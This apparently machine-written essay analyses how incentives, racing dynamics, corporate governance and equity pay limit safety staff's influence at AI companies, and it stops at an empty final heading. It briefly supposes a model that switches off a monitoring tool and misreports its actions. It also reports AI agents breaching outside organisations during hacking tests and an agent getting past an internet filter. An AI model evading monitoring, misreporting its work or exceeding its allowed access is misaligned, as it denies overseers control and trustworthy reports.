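# Do structural incentives erode individual influence in AI safety and policy?

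## What it would mean for incentives to erode a person's influence

AI safety is the effort to find and reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, from deliberate misuse to systems that act against their developers' wishes. AI policy is the work of writing, advising on and enforcing rules for such systems. People in both fields depend on institutions for their pay, their access to models and much of their professional standing. A common worry is that the structural incentives in these institutions gradually erode the influence those people hoped to have. Structural incentives are rewards and penalties that come with a post or an organisation, regardless of the individual. Examples include grants of company shares, promotion criteria, a funder's preferences and the pressure to release a model before a rival does.

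Whether incentives erode a person's influence depends a good deal on what "erode" means. Executives may overrule an employee who objects to a decision, or the employee may gradually adopt the executives' view. The objection fails to change the decision in both cases, but giving the employee more authority would help only in the first.

### Who the people are and where they work

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models, employ safety staff to find or reduce the dangers of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Third-party evaluators such as METR test models or investigate incidents. Nonprofits and university laboratories do research, think tanks work mostly on policy, and governments run bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office.

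*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its author's figure for 2022 was 400. These are one person's estimates, drawn largely from organisations' websites and published work. Staff at two of the organisations have disputed their entries, one as too low and the other as too high, and the method misses academics who work on safety without using the label. On this count, most of the field works outside the companies whose decisions it hopes to change. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI together account for only about 85 of the technical researchers, compared with 31 at METR and about 50 at the UK AI Security Institute.

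A wider definition gives a larger count of safety staff inside the companies. When the companies declined to supply figures, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search staff profiles and other public sources. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in Mint in March 2026, reports that the search found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who hunt for software flaws in return for bounties, which probably explains much of the gap between the two counts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figure too low and again gave no alternative. Anthropic added that safety was "not siloed into one function", which could equally describe a company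 where safety concerns shape every product or one where nobody in particular can stop a launch.

For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at around 5,000. The two counts don't cover the same firms, but safety staff are clearly a small minority even among researchers. The companies are also changing fast. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information. The chart identifies 64 people with power there, including directors and members of an oversight body.

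Outside the companies and governments, much of the money comes from very few donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by one of the smaller funders, shows that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $409 million in 2025. That is roughly 72% of the about $566 million listed for that year, though some money may be counted twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
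|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B (all catastrophic risks) | 75 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | about 1 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |

Many of these figures are Manifund's best guesses, and they cover only grants, not what companies spend on their own safety staff. The number of funders also understates how concentrated the money is. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The newcomer with the largest budget, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

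### Four ways to have no effect

A person has influence over a decision to the extent that the decision depends on their own judgement. If they had judged differently, the outcome would have been different, or at least less likely. Incentives erode this influence only if the person had some to begin with and the incentives reduce it over time.

Suppose an employee named Ines tests models at a frontier AI company. Shortly before a launch, she finds that the new model sometimes switches off a monitoring tool and then misreports what it did. Suppose also that a careful outsider with the same evidence would want the company to delay the launch by two months.

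Under *constraint*, Ines keeps her views but cannot act on them. She writes a memo arguing for delay. The executives read it and launch on schedule, and she still thinks they should have waited.

*Belief change* involves less visible conflict. Ines examines the result, judges it tolerable and raises no objection, so nobody overrules her. Three years earlier, as a graduate student, she would have called the same result disqualifying. Since then she has acquired shares in the company, made friends on the product team and got into the habit of finding innocent explanations.

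With *selection*, a group's views shift because of who joins, who is promoted and who leaves, even though no one changes their mind. Ines would still object, but she quit after the previous launch, or the company chose a candidate who seemed easier to work with. The tester who has the job instead sees no problem with the result, and wouldn't have seen one before joining either.

*Replaceability* differs from the other cases because Ines may get everything she asks for. She objects and the company delays, but the finding was so plain that any competent tester would have reported it, and the company would have delayed for any of them. She acted freely, but her presence made no difference. This is not obviously bad, since a company that responds to danger no matter who is on duty is safer than one that relies on a single conscientious employee. Replaceability should lower Ines's estimate of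 her own impact, but it is bad for everyone else only if whoever held her post would do the wrong thing.

People often call all of this *capture*, but the word more exactly means a steady shift in a person's or body's judgement or decisions toward the interests of those it is meant to check. When Ines's beliefs change in this way, she is captured. Selection can capture a team without changing any individual in it. Under constraint, Ines herself is not captured, but the company's safety process is if her team's objections always give way when acting on them would be expensive. Replaceability need not involve capture.

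In practice, one of the four can lead to another. An employee who loses five arguments may resign, which turns constraint into selection, or may decide that the arguments mattered less than she had thought, which turns it into belief change. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. A right to veto launches would help Ines if she were constrained, but not if she had come to agree with the launch.

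### Evidence that could tell them apart

To show constraint, an investigator needs a dated memo recording the objection, the name of whoever had the right to decide, and the reasons they gave for the decision. A single overruled memo is weak evidence, because the executives may have known more than Ines did, and no sensible organisation accepts every objection. A pattern would be stronger evidence. If technically similar objections succeeded when delay cost little and failed when it cost a lot, money would be the likely explanation.

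Detecting a change in beliefs requires observing the same people at two times. Researchers could ask new recruits which test results should stop a launch, ask them again two years later, and put the same questions to people who turned down an offer from the company. Even a clear shift might reflect learning rather than incentives, since staff see results that outsiders don't and some of their initial fears may have been mistaken. It would help to know whether they had become less worried about all models or mainly about their employer's.

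Selection is easy to mistake for belief change. Suppose six members of a ten-person team thought last year that their company was releasing models too early, and only three think so now. If the team has the same ten members, at least three people changed their minds. If three of the worried members left and three unworried recruits replaced them, perhaps nobody changed their mind. Polling the team each year would give the same results in both cases, so telling them apart requires records that follow individuals through hiring, promotion and departure.

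The difficulty is acute at fast-growing companies. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, Anthropic tripled in size in a year. At least two-thirds of its staff must have arrived within that year, so two surveys twelve months apart would mostly compare different people. It is harder to guess what kind of people any selection favours. Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%* quotes the company's October 2026 research report, which found that managers increasingly assess applicants on "judgment and commitment" over specialised skills that AI tools now automate. Screening for commitment to safety would produce a rather different team from screening for commitment to the company.

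We can see whether a person is replaceable when their post passes to someone else for reasons unrelated to any dispute, such as illness, or when a rota assigns reviewers to models. If otherwise similar models regularly launch later under one reviewer than under another, the individual matters.

Companies that won't disclose how many safety staff they have are unlikely to publish launch memos or reviewer schedules. Outsiders mostly have to rely on testimony, and its two common kinds are both poor evidence of how often incentives erode a person's influence.

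### What leavers and stayers can tell us

Olson quotes two people who left AI companies in early 2026. Zoe Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, warned after leaving that the company was optimising its models for engagement over users' welfare, as Facebook had done. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote in a farewell note that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our ...".

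Resignation letters come only from people who left, so readers can't tell from them whether a company frustrates a few of its safety staff or most of them. Suppose ten people on a safety team of 100 feel powerless, and all ten resign and say why. Now suppose instead that 60 feel powerless, but 50 of them stay for the money or in the hope of doing some good later. In both cases, the public sees ten letters describing powerlessness.

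Statements by current staff have the opposite bias, since they come from people who found staying acceptable. Some stay because they have real influence. Others are waiting for shares they were promised to vest, or become theirs, and have reason to keep quiet until then. Others have adopted the company's view, and they are the hardest group to identify from testimony. Belief change feels like learning to the person it happens to, so they will sincerely report that the company listens to them. They are also unlikely to resign in protest. Public testimony is therefore far more likely to reveal constraint than belief change, and a reader who relies on it will tend to think constraint is the main problem whether or not it is.

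A letter can still be useful evidence. If it names a decision, a date and a broken promise, outsiders can check those details, and a single confirmed case refutes the claim that such things never happen. Hitzig warns about a practice, and evidence about OpenAI's products could support or undermine that warning. Sharma's sentence names no decision, and it is consistent with constraint but also with an honest disagreement about trade-offs.

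### The case for unusual influence

There is a serious argument that individuals in AI have more influence than people in comparable jobs elsewhere, because technical talent is scarce and employers have a reason to listen to people they cannot replace. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) calls access to technical talent the bottleneck for safety work and for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. According to the paper, few organisations beyond a handful of companies and academic groups can do the difficult parts at production speed. The pool of people who build models may be even smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to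 develop a frontier model.

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin argues that this already happens. Companies fear that their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and hire talent, and many insiders want to do the right thing anyway. He says pressure from staff, journalists and advocates has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it. He made the argument shortly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, so it does not assume that objecting is safe.

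One person can also have a lot of influence when few people do the work. Even Olson, whose column criticizes the companies, notes that one person was the primary author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84-page set of guidelines for its model Claude. In grantmaking, Manifund lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as having about one full-time staff member and $40 million to give in 2026, so whoever holds that job can decide whether a new research group exists.

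I would not expect scarcity to protect influence across the board, though.

A company can value a researcher's experiments and still ignore her opinion of the launch date. Her threat to leave works only if executives believe she would quit over this issue and fear losing her more than delaying the launch. Having scarce skills also doesn't stop her beliefs from changing, and it gives her employer more reason to use shares to keep her.

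The scarcity may not last, either. *How much technical talent is there?* looks for substitutes among the machine-learning staff of consulting firms, some of which employ hundreds of thousands of people. At Anthropic, junior recruits fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and Mint reports that by August 2026 AI agents were working six times as many hours as the employees who directed them. These changes probably weaken the bargaining position of junior staff. They may strengthen the position of senior people whose judgement the company still cannot automate, and the case for unusual influence is most plausible for those people.

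## How competition and ownership limit what anyone inside a company can decide

Suppose Ines, the tester who wanted a two-month delay, persuades every executive at her company that she is right. The company may still launch on schedule because the executives expect a rival to release a similar model within weeks. Ines is still constrained, but the power to veto the launch would help her less than it seems, because using it might only let a less cautious company take the lead.

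### The race as a game

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a mathematical game in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of precautions.

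Suppose a leader has a capability of 0.6, and a rival with a capability of 0.5 has chosen a safety level of s = 0.2. The rival's score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the leader wins only if its own safety level is below 0.3.

| Leader's safety | Leader's score | Rival's score | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.30 | Leader | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Rival | 0.80 |

The more careful choice leads to the more dangerous outcome. Even a leader that cared only about avoiding disaster would choose 0.29.

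The rival can respond by cutting its safety to 0.18, which raises its score to 0.32. It then wins unless the leader cuts its own safety to 0.27. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. Where it stops depends on enmity, e, their measure of how much a team minds losing. A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

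Let the leader's advantage in capability be Δ, here 0.1. If the leader's safety level is s, the rival can win only by setting its own just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected utility of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected utility is s(1 − e). The rival therefore gains nothing by undercutting when s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. This means the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being undercut. With e = 1 that level is 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 0.9. With e = 0.5 the risk is 0.8, and with e = 0.1 the leader can take every precaution.

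The paper gives all teams the same e, but in this derivation only the rival's e matters, and the leader's own motives have no effect. To stay ahead of the same rival, a company run by altruists would have to cut as many corners as one run for profit.

When capabilities are public, adding competitors raises the risk. With e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is two-thirds for two teams and five-sixths for five. More information also raises the risk. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the risk for two teams falls to one-half. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the game and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which is one-sixth for two teams with public capabilities. A binding agreement to take every precaution would triple that to one-half, but neither team can achieve this alone.

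The game still leaves individuals some influence. In the example, an employee who raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.29 lowers the risk from 0.9 to 0.71, and the company keeps its lead. If staff at the trailing company raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.3, the leader can go up to 0.39 and still win. But nobody at the leading company can make it much safer than its rival and keep it in front unless its advantage in capability is large.

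### Which of the assumptions hold

The result depends on several assumptions: the first team wins everything, safety slows teams down, the teams know how large the danger is, nobody punishes recklessness, and each team acts as a single decision-maker.

AI companies can currently compete without coming first. Several sell comparable models at the same time, and Fried and Reiter (2026) observe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that OpenAI's competitors are catching up with it or may have overtaken it. A company that launches two months late loses customers, but it can launch again. Coming first could matter more if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, because a small lead might then grow quickly. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities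 were improving at about twice the previous rate, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own AI tools.

Safety and speed conflict in some cases but not all. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes the company's prospectus, which describes a culture where capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". Some safety work fits that description, and companies have a commercial reason to do it, since customers will pay for a model that reliably follows instructions. But the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described a trade-off to CNBC. He said Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but would maybe drive at only 90 while it worked out how to do so safely. Disputes are more likely over safety work that doesn't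 improve the product, such as two extra months of testing.

In the game, every team knows that s = 0.29 means a 71% risk, but real companies have no such number. Executives who think the danger is small will cut more corners than the game predicts, and a persuasive safety researcher could change their estimate. The game leaves out this kind of influence, which may be the most important kind that safety staff have.

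A team that skips safety precautions can also lose revenue if it is caught. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which others may discover that a team is skipping precautions and stop using its products. Suppose two teams share a market worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and a team that skips them works three times as fast. If both teams take precautions, each earns 1. If only one does, the other takes three-quarters of the market and earns 3, unless it is caught, in which case it earns nothing. In that round, skipping precautions earns more on average only if the chance of discovery is below two-thirds. How well the model describes AI depends on whether outsiders can detect unsafe development and whether customers or governments would react that strongly.

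Founders, investors, directors and employees want different things, so it is wrong to assume that a company has a single decision-maker. Its ownership determines whose wishes prevail when safety costs money.

### The trust at Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Twitter's sale to explain why this could matter. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than its directors' advisers thought it was worth, the directors could not refuse merely because they considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to weigh such concerns.

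The legal form allows directors to put the public benefit ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and Fried and Reiter find no instruction in its charter on how directors should weigh that benefit against investors' interests. Under Delaware law, the directors owe no duty to the public the company promises to benefit. OpenAI's charter, as written, is stricter because it requires directors to ignore investors' interests on matters of safety and security.

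Anthropic added a second safeguard, an independent body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents it as a way to hold directors accountable when their decisions "reach far beyond Anthropic". The trust holds a single share that pays nothing but lets it elect directors.

News reports differ on how many directors the trust controls. NPR puts the number at four of seven, which would be a majority. According to Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors and shareholders elect another three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the shareholder votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control. So if the trustees and founders disagreed, the trust could be sure of only three seats.

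The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a launch, the trustees would have to hear about the problem, agree that it was serious, and persuade or replace enough directors to overrule the management. They could hardly do this in the few weeks before a release. They would also need technical advice, since none of the four serving trustees comes from AI safety research. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists them as the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Someone like Ines could have considerable influence over them if her findings reached them.

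The power to remove the trust has changed hands. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes "a kind of failsafe" that allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not disclose the required majority, which was to grow over time. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch and assume that it works mainly as a threat, because directors who expect investors to use it will avoid decisions that investors strongly oppose. But they doubt that investors would use it when humanity was actually at risk.

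After the company's stock market listing in November 2026, dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR. Investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves, and any one founder can block its removal. But the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If it counts here too, the seven together could dissolve the trust without any other shareholder's vote. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" in a fight over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months, which is almost exactly the delay Ines wanted.

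### What the listing changed

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, and ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion.

The company's new shareholders have very little formal power. Lichtenberg explains that ordinary shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many the company issues. The prospectus warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders' share carries the rest of the vote, and each founder keeps a say in it even after giving away 98% of their own stock. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes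 how the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms. This would still make it slow for outsiders to take over.

Shareholders can apply pressure in other ways. Tallarita told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that are "bad for the bottom line", the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company. Employees will notice too, since many now own shares they can sell. Gadinis also expects the listing to do some good, because a public company has to answer more questions. He thinks the resulting disclosure could be as powerful a check as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure.

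A falling share price is less dangerous for these founders than for most chief executives, because nobody can vote them out. It would mainly make it harder for the company to raise money by selling shares or to recruit staff by offering them stock. But Anthropic needs money and staff to keep up with its rivals, so the founders' votes protect them from investors but not from competition. Since the founders hold so much of the power, an employee who wants to slow a launch has to persuade them or people they listen to.

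Fried and Reiter doubt that any such structure achieves much at a single company. If one company turns down a profitable opportunity for the sake of its mission, companies without similar guardians will rush to take it. The leader who chooses 0.5 and loses in the worked example is in this position. They add that guardians can do too much as well as too little. When OpenAI's nonprofit directors tried to fire Sam Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, he returned, and all but one of the original directors left. Fried and Reiter's only other example of failure is a dispute between the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and its owner, Unilever, over sales in Israel. Two cases can't establish how often such arrangements fail, but the OpenAI case does show that legal control over a company gives directors little power if its staff can work elsewhere.

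### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company's models need as they become more dangerous. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Fried and Reiter quote a similar account from The Wall Street Journal, which said Anthropic would end the practice if a competitor released a comparable or superior model.

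The exemption implies a competitive reason. Once a rival has released something equally dangerous, Anthropic would lose its position by pausing and would remove little danger from the world. Fried and Reiter also attribute the change to competition. In an essay that September, Amodei made the related argument that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

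This is close to what the racing game predicts. A leader can maintain safety of at most Δ/e, so a company can stop for a while if its lead is large but not if it has none. But a company that preferred revenue to caution could adopt the same exemption, especially if it gets to judge whether its own lead is significant. Anthropic announced $30 billion of new investment at a valuation of $380 billion twelve days before the new policy took effect. Competition was therefore not the only reason to avoid a pause, though the announcement doesn't show that investors asked for the change.

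The change also weakened the position of safety staff. Under the old policy, a tester who showed that the safeguards were inadequate could point to a written promise to stop. Now she also has to win an argument about how far behind the competitors are, which she probably knows less about than the executives do.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, both companies stopped some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. *Improving our alignment and security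 efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training, testing and any use of tools by its most capable models. Press accounts differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India cites an agent that got past an internet filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press cites earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it shelved a model planned for October. Grande (2026) reports in Law360 that by 30 November the leaders of both companies were citing their voluntary pauses as they called for tighter rules.

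The pauses refute the crude version of the racing argument, which says that no company ever slows down unless its rivals are forced to slow down too. They are consistent with the game itself, in which a leader can be as cautious as its lead allows. The August pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work, and two leading companies paused around the same time, so neither had much reason to fear that the other would pull ahead.

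Public incidents may also have changed what each company stood to gain by continuing. After a break-in that made the news, another one could bring lawsuits, new laws or the loss of customers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates how large such a risk must be to change the choices of two players who each commit to always being safe or always being unsafe. Two safe players earn an expected 59 each. An unsafe player facing a safe one earns 121.6 but risks losing everything. If the probability of that loss is below about 52%, the only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe, and if it is above about 92%, the only stable outcome is for both to be safe. Between those values, both outcomes are stable because each player does best by matching the other.

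*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar pattern when two firms can continuously adjust their speed between a full stop and the maximum. Greater danger favours slowing down, but at intermediate levels of danger both racing and pausing can be equilibria. On this account, an incident could move companies from a situation where racing is the only equilibrium to one where each will pause if the other does. The August pauses fit this account, though each company had its own incident and may have stopped regardless of what the other did.

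The incidents may also have changed the executives' beliefs about the danger, with publicity having little effect. An equally alarming discovery that the public never heard about would help separate the two explanations. The closest case is Claude Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to this model because internal tests had revealed powerful hacking abilities, although no public incident had forced it to act. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, for general use. A company can therefore hold back for reasons other than publicity. But restricting a release is a smaller sacrifice than halting training, and Gadinis told NPR that Anthropic did so "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack".

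If a company stopped for months while a rival moved ahead, that would be strong evidence against the racing argument. Neither company's August pause comes close to that. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Unlike the February policy, his promise makes no exception for when a competitor has a comparable model, so the two commitments will conflict if Anthropic finds a serious problem while it is behind.

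Even a long pause might be weak evidence of individual influence. After the Hugging Face break-in, almost any head of safety would have asked OpenAI to stop, and the company would have had the same reasons to agree whoever asked. The decision to restrict Mythos is a better case for studying personal influence, because someone had to judge the test results before any harm had occurred.

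## How pay and company shares affect judgement and speech

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so whoever judged the Mythos test results probably owned shares in the company that stood to earn money from releasing the model. Shares could keep people in jobs they would otherwise leave, make it expensive to criticise the company, or bias their judgement of how dangerous a model is. An employee who keeps quiet to protect her shares is constrained, whereas one who sees less danger because she owns shares has changed her beliefs.

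### From grant to sale

Companies that pay employees in shares grant them either options, which let them buy shares later at a price set at the time of the grant, or stock units, which turn into shares once they meet certain conditions. The main condition is usually that they keep working there. Parts of the grant vest as they do so, and an employee who leaves normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

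Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, though the company may occasionally buy some back. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 offer by Anthropic that let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, for no more than $2 million per person. A stock market listing lets shareholders sell on the open market, but most companies bar employees from selling for the first three to six months. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and they can sell another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), many must then schedule their sales in advance to prevent them from trading on inside information.

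Suppose Ines's company granted her 120,000 options two years ago. Each lets her buy one share for $3, and they vest evenly over four years. The company has now listed at $83 a share, so each option is worth $80 to her. She has used 6,000 options to buy shares and sold those shares immediately.

| Ines's options | Value at $83 | Loss if she resigns | Loss if the share price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
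| 6,000 vested and sold | $480,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 54,000 vested and unsold | $4.32M | $0 | $448,000 |
| 60,000 unvested | $4.8M | $4.8M | $498,000 |

Only the unvested options give her a financial reason to stay, and that reason weakens every month as they vest, unless the company grants her more. Public criticism could cost her more than resigning would, because the company might dismiss her and the news might also lower the value of her vested options, though selling beforehand would protect her from a fall in the price. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, threatened even the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company.

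The table can't show whether the options affect her judgement. They might do so whether or not they have vested, and money she has already received might still make her feel loyal to the company.

### What Anthropic's staff hold

NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in combined equity. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) explains that the estimate applies the $83 offer price to options on 1.77 billion shares and to 1.03 billion stock units, all outstanding at the end of September 2026. Mint says the total excludes the seven founders, who each hold between 230 million and 240 million shares. The average of about $44 million per employee therefore leaves out the founders' fortunes, each of which NPR puts at more than $20 billion.

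The average is still rough. It leaves out shares that employees already own outright and ignores the $2.91 they must pay, on average, to use each option, although deducting this lowers it only to about $43 million. More importantly, it counts awards that have not vested. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report, puts option holders' paper gains in September at $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested. NDTV Profit adds that staff had not yet met the service condition for the stock units. If so, more than half of the total still depended on people staying at the company.

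Holdings are probably very uneven. Options granted through 2023 let employees buy shares at an average of 52 cents, but more than four-fifths of the current staff arrived after the end of 2024, when the company had only about 940 employees. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders, about 11% of the staff, hold at least $100 million each. Together they would own at least a quarter of the $232 billion. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites Hill's estimates that 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 5,100 hold more than $1 million. On those figures, the median employee has not much more than $10 million. Hill's numbers come from a model, and the company's filing doesn't disclose what individuals own. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees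 have at least $1 million in vested equity.

The value of employees' shares depends more on when they joined the company than on how much authority they have. An administrative assistant who joined in 2022 could lose more from a delayed launch than a senior tester who joined this year.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that they were trading at $82 before the market opened on 24 November, and attributes the fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares. Each dollar on the share price is worth about $2.8 billion to the staff, or roughly $530,000 to the average employee, so the fall from the first day's close cost the average employee about $8 million on paper. But employees who can buy shares at $2.91 still have almost all of the value they had at the offer price, so the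 fall has hardly weakened their reasons to stay.

### Whether options discourage whistleblowing

The most relevant evidence on silence comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined 663 US companies that faced a total of 784 shareholder lawsuits for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. It compared them with companies in an executive pay database that had no alleged violation.

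According to Posner (2016), a lawyer who summarised the study, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares while the misreporting was going on, compared with 1.62% at the other companies. The accused companies had granted 2.17% beforehand, and granted 1.67% after the misreporting came to light. Accused companies where no employee blew the whistle had granted options on 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those with a whistleblower.

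We would expect this pattern if options discouraged employees from reporting fraud. An employee who exposes inflated profits lowers the price of shares that she hopes to sell. Call and colleagues also suspect that managers grant options partly to keep employees quiet, which is a stronger claim. Companies had other reasons to grant options during a fraud, such as conserving cash or recruiting while their shares looked attractive.

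The study shows only a correlation, since nobody assigned options to companies at random. Companies that paid in options may have differed in other ways that made whistleblowing less likely, such as having fewer employees who knew about the fraud. Call and colleagues describe the evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone did or did not speak. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published reply, makes the same point and describes the evidence as "puzzling in several respects".

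Shares may also encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that long-term shareholders benefit when somebody stops a fraud before it gets out of control. AI company staff who hold shares have a similar interest in preventing accidents. If Ines expects a faulty model to cause a break-in that halves the share price next year, her unvested options give her a reason to object now.

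A shareholder's interests diverge from the public's when most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose launching on time would make the company 5% more valuable but carries a 1% chance of a disaster that makes its shares worthless. A shareholder who cares only about money should favour the launch, because it raises the expected value of her shares by about 4%. The calculation is the same whether the disaster would bankrupt one company or kill a million people, because she can't lose more than her shares are worth.

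Fraud also differs from most AI safety disputes in that an accountant who finds false entries usually knows they are wrong. Ines has to decide whether a strange test result justifies a two-month delay, which leaves much more room for her interests to affect what she believes.

### Whether money changes judgement

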